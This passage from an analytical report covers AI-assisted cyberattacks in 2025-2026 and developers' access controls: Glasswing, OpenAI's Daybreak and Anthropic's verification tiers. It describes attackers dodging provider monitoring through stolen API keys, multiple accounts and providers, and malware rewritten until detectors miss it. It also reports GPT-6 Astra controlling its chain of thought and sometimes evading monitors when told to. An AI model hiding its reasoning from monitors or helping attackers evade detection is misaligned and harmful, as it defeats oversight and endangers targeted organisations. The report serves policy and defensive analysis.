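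It is also unclear why a state espionage group would use an American service that monitors its customers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she would have expected such a group to build something in-house, and suspected the group wanted to be seen. That theory fits poorly with the elaborate efforts at concealment that Graham described. He thought the group probably chose Claude because it was better at coding and at working as an agent.

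On balance, the central claim that Claude carried out much of a real espionage campaign under human direction is credible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the best public models of early 2026 completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, though none finished it. A model that capable could plausibly have done most of the work in 2025 and still have needed people at the difficult points. There is much less reason to trust the exact percentage of the work attributed to Claude.

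### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download a ready-made framework. The cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all on general release. Four of them give an idea of the range:

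| Operators, as Anthropic judged them | Organisations targeted | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | more than 20 | mail records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records from one government authority |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | about 50 | student data from an education company; citizens' addresses from a government agency |
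| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | internal access to at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | credentials from one AI vendor; no access to the unreleased Claude model it was after |

Working alone, the activist got into a third of the targets, while the state-backed GTG-1002 had got into only a handful out of thirty in 2025. The activist's targets were different and probably easier, so the comparison doesn't measure progress, but it does support Anthropic's view that a sophisticated operation no longer implies a sophisticated operator. The students are a weaker example than they sound, because one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another.

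More autonomy did not always mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches Anthropic describes. Automation mainly reduced the time and work an attack took, so criminals could go from first access to stealing data in two or three hours and attack victims that previously would not have been worth the effort.

The methods were mostly old ones, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. OpenAI, which had disrupted over 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, had described a similar pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). It believed attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster and were not gaining new offensive capability from its models.

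That became harder to maintain in 2026. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw. The student group in Anthropic's report also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. By September, Google was warning that attackers' agents needed less human direction (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*).

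Attackers also hide from monitoring by stealing API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a model. The provider then attributes the attack to an innocent customer, who is also billed for it. The activist's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. These periods suggest that monitoring had not become much faster since GTG-1002, although Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the activity. Stolen keys also weaken identity checks, because the person using the model is not the customer whose identity the provider checked.

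### The misuse that threat reports miss

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes are the most notable ones, not typical ones. They show what some attackers managed to do, but not how often customers misuse Claude or what fraction of that misuse Anthropic catches. Its detectors also do not find everything on their own. Anthropic began its internal review of one propaganda operation in the same report after a tip from outside investigators.

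The absence of cases can also be misleading. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Mythos has far fewer users, Fable had been out for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and a successful deception would have gone unreported.

A provider sees only the part of an attack that passes through its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company might see only a few fragments that look harmless. Sharing indicators helps if every provider involved is monitoring for misuse, but no provider can monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers. If careful attackers prefer such models, the published cases over-represent attackers who were careless or needed the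 best model available.

Evidence from victims can fill part of this gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at breached organisations as well as on the use of Google's Gemini models, and a November update from the group also covers other companies' tools. Investigators who start from a break-in can find an attack whichever model the intruder used, although they may struggle to establish whether the intruder used one.

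The organisation under attack can also detect the intrusion. The NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. They may become harder to detect, because the Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware until the products no longer did.

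## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it would give the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. This controlled who could use the model from the outset, whereas a provider that relies on monitoring can act only after some misuse has occurred.

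Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, the strongest Anthropic had built, and its skill at cyber offence came from general coding ability. Restricting access therefore also affected people who wanted help with ordinary programming or research. Anthropic says in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The restriction was voluntary, and other developers could choose differently, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

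### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

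Members could use the model only for cybersecurity, which included scanning their own and open-source code and attacking their own systems as a test. Anthropic ran classifiers in the background to look for three kinds of activity:

- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which almost never have an innocent purpose
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities

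The classifiers flagged this activity but did not block it, because blocking exploit development would have stopped some of the work Anthropic wanted members to do. Anthropic relied on vetting the organisations instead. A dishonest employee at one of them could have used the model's full abilities until Anthropic noticed.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had served individual security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access in the combined programme, and Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access.

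### The head-start argument

Anthropic expected other developers to build comparable models soon, and some to release them without effective safeguards. Defenders who get such a model early can repair flaws before attackers are able to find them. Even a temporary delay in general release is therefore worthwhile.

In March, before the launch, Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement that Anthropic had made public by mistake. In it, Anthropic predicted an "upcoming wave" of models able to exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. In June, the company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

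The argument depends on five claims, and evidence could count against each of them:

1. Mythos Preview would give attackers much more than the models already on sale. This is false if public models can find and exploit the same flaws.
2. Rivals will catch up soon, but not immediately. If a rival already has an equal model, there is no head start. If rivals need many years, there is no hurry, and withholding the model for that long becomes expensive.
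3. Attackers would use the kind of flaw that the model finds. This is false if they keep getting in with stolen passwords and flaws that already have patches.
4. Defenders repair the flaws, and users install the repairs, before comparable models spread. This is false if reported flaws pile up unrepaired.
5. Only the chosen defenders have the model in the meantime. A theft or leak would falsify this.

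Within weeks, press reports raised doubts about whether only the chosen defenders had the model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, though not for cyberattacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

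Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the group had gained access. If Bloomberg was right, the restriction failed on the first day, at a supplier, so vetting the members did not prevent it. The group also still had access when Bloomberg published about two weeks later, so Anthropic's monitoring had apparently not stopped it.

### Was the model really so far ahead?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, and that no catastrophe had followed when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without a comparable restriction.

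In June, Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had received a stronger one. Several tests were also too easy to show a difference, because both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests of exploit development, the version that members used was clearly better.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in cyber capability and Mythos Preview about seven, but the margins of error overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that the restriction on Mythos Preview was unnecessary, since GPT-5.5 was less capable and had not been out for long.

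The sceptics have a stronger case about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among the most heavily checked pieces of open-source software, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in a given piece of code may be easier than finding it in a whole program.

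By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than the 2025 average. Both increases may be partly due to the organisations spending more on searching.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's capabilities were not just hype. The model's advance in building exploits gives some support to the decision to withhold it, because attackers need working exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which suggests that defenders could have done much of the searching with models they could already buy.

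For about three and a half months, Glasswing's members had a model that was clearly better at finding vulnerabilities than any Anthropic sold to everyone else. That lead ended on 24 July, when Anthropic publicly released Opus 5, which had similar skill. Their lead in building exploits lasted longer because Opus 5 was weaker at that.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A Korean news report, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), gives Anthropic's figures for April to July as more than 129,000 vulnerabilities, 33,000 of them high-risk.

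Outsiders cannot tell how many of these the partners repaired. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without the repairs appearing in Anthropic's public records. Encouragingly, one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what it showed in May.

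| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. The November backlog would be even larger if Anthropic still counted duplicate reports.

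A harsher count came in November from VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. Its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the list contained 5,276 findings, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had not yet reported the other 193.

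Garrity's 217 and Anthropic's 629 come from the same records. Anthropic counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen found that the 217 are the flaws among those 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. About 400 of the 4,866 flaws that VulnCheck lists only as reported therefore seem to have patches already. Even by Anthropic's count, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

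VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is less convincing on duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The increase therefore shows that Anthropic had been reporting the same bugs more than once, which wastes maintainers' time. It is little evidence for Garrity's interpretation that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

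Garrity also tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found that attackers had exploited only two. He considers this evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger, but it could equally mean that maintainers patched the flaws in time. Still, attackers in 2026 mostly kept to old methods, so it is unproven that they would have used many of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

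### Why unrepaired flaws use up the head start

Early access to a model helps defenders only to the extent that they patch flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose volunteers can repair ten flaws a month and have a six-month head start. They will have repaired 60 flaws by the end of it, whether their model found 100 or 10,000. Attackers can then use their own model to look for the rest, and the patches protect only those who install them.

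Finding more flaws can still help if it lets the volunteers repair the worst ones first, but they need reliable severity ratings to do that. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. False alarms also take up time. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

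Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment before Poireault's article appeared. It had already given three reasons for the low number of patches in May:

- Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed.
- Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably misses some patches.
- The flood of reports was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

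The 90-day argument was still partly valid in November, because about half of the live entries in the ledger had appeared since early September. But it can't explain why so many older ones remained open. The shortage of people explains more, and Anthropic agrees that it is the main obstacle. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The same day, when it announced a wider defence programme called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought a "sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

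To go faster, Anthropic now sends many findings to open-source projects without outside review. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way. Projects can also enrol in a free service called OSS Scanner, which delivers reports as soon as the model produces them. This removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they examined. They examined only a sixth of all candidates, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. Cornelißen's small scanning service checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that careful checking can matter more than reporting many findings.

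Organisations that repair their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as had been patched by November through Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. Opus 4.7 was a public model whose cyber skills Anthropic had tried to reduce. Anthropic attributes the difference to staffing, since companies employ people to make repairs and open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

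### Who was left out

This difference underlies the complaint that Glasswing mostly helped those who were already well off. SecurityPal (2026), a security vendor, pointed out in June that large companies were repairing their own code faster, while the same large volume of findings had led to only 75 fixes for serious flaws in open-source software. Ten of the eleven launch partners were large American companies.

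Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of those that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people while giving few organisations access, and a repair to Linux or Firefox also helps people in countries with no partner. But this approach doesn't help a small supplier of hospital software whose code no partner uses. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, and it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools.

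The choice of countries was political as well as technical. At the launch, Anthropic presented the programme partly as a matter of US and allied security, and it consulted the US government before expanding it. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reported that the new members came from countries that work closely with the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Admitting only trusted countries makes leaks less likely, but attackers can then target the countries that Anthropic left out.

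Small maintainers could apply for access through a separate open-source programme, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. These credits pay for model use, but most maintainers lack time. OSS Scanner is also not meant for the projects that are struggling most. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a service for projects "already able to keep up with verified high/critical vulnerability reports", and normally excludes new projects.

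Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run such work. According to 정, Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself in October, and the US government was helping to vet new applicants for the Specialized Access level.

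## Verified access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic picked most of Glasswing's members because their software is important. Under trusted access, security professionals apply instead, and the developer checks who they are before loosening a model's restrictions for them or giving them a model trained for security work. OpenAI opened such a programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and Anthropic runs a similar one called the Cyber Verification Program.

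OpenAI admits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it is hard to tell the purpose of a request from the request alone. Knowing who is asking gives the developer another piece of evidence about that purpose.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most cyber-capable model at the time. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer safeguards during security work. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware and unauthorised testing, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity.

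A week after the Glasswing announcement in April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to decide access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate those decisions over time.

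The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse less and to do specialised jobs, such as analysing a program without its source code. OpenAI was more selective with this model than its principle suggests. Only customers in the highest tiers qualified, and OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

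GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how the levels of access differ. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, which a defender might need to confirm that a fix works. With default access, OpenAI's safeguards flag the chat, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model builds the demonstration.

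The second user asks to try the demonstration on a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees. The request names a target but contains no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI therefore relies on its vetting of the user and the user's promise to stay within the law in a case where the ordinary model would have refused.

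OpenAI continued to block users with trusted access to GPT-5.5 from using it to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models also needed a phishing-resistant login, which a fake website cannot capture. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system provided one.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak:

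- **Daybreak Blue** gives users a general-purpose model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that OpenAI normally runs around it. It covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and responding to a break-in.
- **Daybreak Red** gives users models that OpenAI has trained for security, at first GPT-5.6-Cyber. It covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

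Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company verifies their identity, requires legal attestations, restricts them to approved uses and monitors their activity. From September it required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

OpenAI also measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters barely changed the completion rate because the model itself still refused these requests, so OpenAI needed a separately trained model for Red. The test measures how often the models comply and provides little evidence of how good their help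 is or what someone with a Blue account could obtain with a jailbreak.

### The High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's decisions about releasing a model depend partly on its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that dates from December 2023. One of the framework's two thresholds for cyber capability is High, which a model reaches if it removes obstacles that currently limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

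OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach the higher threshold, Critical. The model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports rapid progress, with scores on capture-the-flag exercises rising from 27% for a model from August 2025 to 76% for one from November. A High rating did not prevent general release. OpenAI judged in April that its safeguards, which included safety training specific to cyber offence, were good enough for broad use of its current models. It reserved more restrictive deployment for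 models it had deliberately made permissive.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased general-purpose model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. It also delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports.

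After a short delay, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day it confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given for cyber capability. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users, according to The National (2026).

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version of Astra could perform defensive tasks, but OpenAI restricted access to other cyber capabilities. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Even members of Daybreak Blue had to wait for Astra, and in November OpenAI was still widening an early test of the model for defensive work.

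The Critical rating therefore led OpenAI to delay release by a few weeks, tighten its internal security and strengthen the safeguards on the public version. In April, Anthropic had responded to a large jump in capability by withholding Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model, but it depends heavily on safeguards that have to work for every user.

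The jump seems real. The testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a test involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores do not show where the Critical threshold lies, which remains OpenAI's judgement.

Astra also made one kind of monitoring less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found it better behaved overall, with about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But those flags also come from monitoring, so they would understate Astra's misbehaviour if it had learned to hide more of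 it.

### GPT-6 Cyber

Astra reached Critical as a general-purpose model, while GPT-5.6-Cyber had stayed at High despite extra security training. Before Astra, specialised training had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse than Sol on the harder ExploitBench at the usual turn limit. It also scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

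GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, was a clearer advance. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. This is close to what *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* called for, and the opposite of Anthropic's restraint with Opus 5.

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports on OpenAI's own research with GPT-6 Cyber. Researchers using the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Of those 948 vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

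The Linux total is more than five times OpenAI's total with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The improvement over the previous specialised model may be smaller, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had already found more than 400 serious flaws in a popular kernel that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI reported the flaws it found with GPT-6 Cyber to the software's owners, who have patched them, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). A far smaller share of the flaws Anthropic has reported in open-source software has been patched.

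OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. OpenAI also added stricter identity and account checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. The model must check in with OpenAI more often when a customer makes a high-risk request.

Identity checks cannot reduce the risk that a model will attack a system its user never meant it to touch. To address this risk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulated version of its July incident at Hugging Face, so that the model would learn to follow instructions about which systems are off limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying "within the scope that researchers set", and the company's internal tests showed an improvement over earlier models. This training should help careful customers, but it offers much less protection against dishonest ones,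 who can tell the model that a victim's network is within the scope.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around the same models that its other customers use, whereas a Daybreak Red customer gets a separately trained model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

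| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | individuals and organisations | organisations | organisations |
| Permitted work | responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | testing critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
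| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, with delays in practice | none |

Defense Access is easy to apply for, even though only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April. An individual needs a paid plan, government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. However, the tier does not cover exploit development or penetration testing, and Anthropic keeps stricter safeguards on it than on the two higher tiers.

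Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A testing company can show, for example, an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller company without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants must also attest that they carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outbound network connections.

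Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most critical infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, because they can run systems such as power grids without being able to attack them.

No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system until it stops working) or mass destruction of data. Anthropic also keeps its safeguards for other fields, such as biology. By default, people at Anthropic can review activity that its automated systems flag.

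Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which Shao says gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails. Three leading American developers have thus accepted that some customers should get capabilities they withhold from the public.

### The theory of differential access

These programmes are forms of differential access, a strategy of distributing advanced cyber capabilities so that they help defenders more than attackers. The strategy is based on the premise that attackers can get capable models elsewhere, so a developer that denies everyone its tools may leave attackers better equipped than defenders.

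The strategy allows for three approaches, from the least restrictive to the most:

- **Promote access:** the developer encourages wide use, perhaps with credits or early access for useful defenders. This suits a model that adds little to the capabilities attackers already have.
- **Manage access:** the developer gives more dangerous capabilities to customers it has identified and can monitor. Daybreak, Defense Access and Red Team Access are examples.
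- **Deny by default:** the developer gives the most dangerous capabilities to a few chosen defenders and nobody else. The original Glasswing came close to this.

The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. A developer should ask how many people rely on the defender and whether the defender can keep control of a powerful tool while using it. These considerations can conflict, since a small hospital or water company may be essential to a town but have no staff who could run such a model safely.

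Anthropic's rules for managed services let an approved company's staff use Claude on a customer's systems and hand over a finished report, while the customer never uses the model directly. The company needs separate approval to offer this service. A hospital, for example, can get a security test without becoming another place from which an attacker could steal access to the model.

Verified access assumes that a developer can tell defenders from attackers and that approved accounts stay with the people they were approved for. It also has to admit enough defenders to make a difference.

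### A verified person can still attack

Checking an applicant's identity and professional credentials doesn't establish how they will use their access. A certified penetration tester, for example, could break into systems without a client's permission. One of the undergraduates in the espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had interned at a security company, which would normally strengthen an application to this kind of programme.

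Anthropic tries to assess more than identity. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whom an organisation's work ultimately serves, and is more cautious when the main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. It also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. These checks may exclude a front company, but they can't establish whether a system's owner has consented to a particular test. Anthropic mostly relies on the applicant's word for that, as OpenAI does with its legal attestations.

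Identity checks still make misuse harder. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign spread its work over many accounts, which is more difficult if each account requires a different real person or registered business. If a verified user attacks someone, the developer can also give that user's name to the police. This should deter consultants who would lose their careers, but it probably won't deter intelligence officers who use false passports.

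### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An attacker who cannot pass the checks may take over the account of someone who has. Verified accounts are more valuable to attackers because the developer has loosened the safeguards on them. In two cases from 2026, attackers used stolen API keys for Anthropic's models, for about a month in one case and about three weeks in the other.

Both companies have strengthened logins to guard against credential theft. OpenAI's hardware keys protect individual accounts against stolen passwords. Anthropic currently limits API keys in Defense Access to seven days. Under that limit, a thief with a copied key would have had at most a week to use it, not a month. Anthropic will stop allowing these keys on 15 December, and customers in the two higher tiers already have to turn them off on its own platform. An intruder who controls a customer's computer is harder to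 stop, because they may be able to take each new key or use a session the real user has opened.

Stronger logins are also less effective when the account holder shares access willingly. A member can lend or sell a hardware key along with the account, and a selfie taken at application does not show who is using the account six months later. Anthropic's limits on the number of users make large-scale sharing harder to hide in the two higher tiers. Its terms prohibit members from serving outside customers without approval, and it can withdraw access from those who do.

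### Monitoring and the customer's secrets

A user's identity is weak evidence of their purpose, so the developer has to monitor what approved users do. Some customers have arranged zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. They may have good reason for this, because security work exposes unpatched flaws and clients' private code. But it leaves the developer with few records to examine when an attack is spread over many requests.

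OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with restrictions for customers with zero data retention and for those who use its models through another company's platform. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention, but Anthropic offered some of them access through a separate workspace where it could keep the data.

Anthropic still requires data retention in principle, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now join the programme without data retention for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that sells access to Claude, does not yet support human review of safety flags. Anthropic therefore admits only exempt organisations there, although these are the customers it can monitor least.

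Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control. That could protect their secrets from a leak at Anthropic while keeping a record for investigations.

Monitoring also requires defenders to trust the developer. In late October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to help "improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Members objected that OpenAI might use their work to train models that competed with them. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The members' alarm was understandable given the wording of the initial message.

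### Defenders who do not qualify

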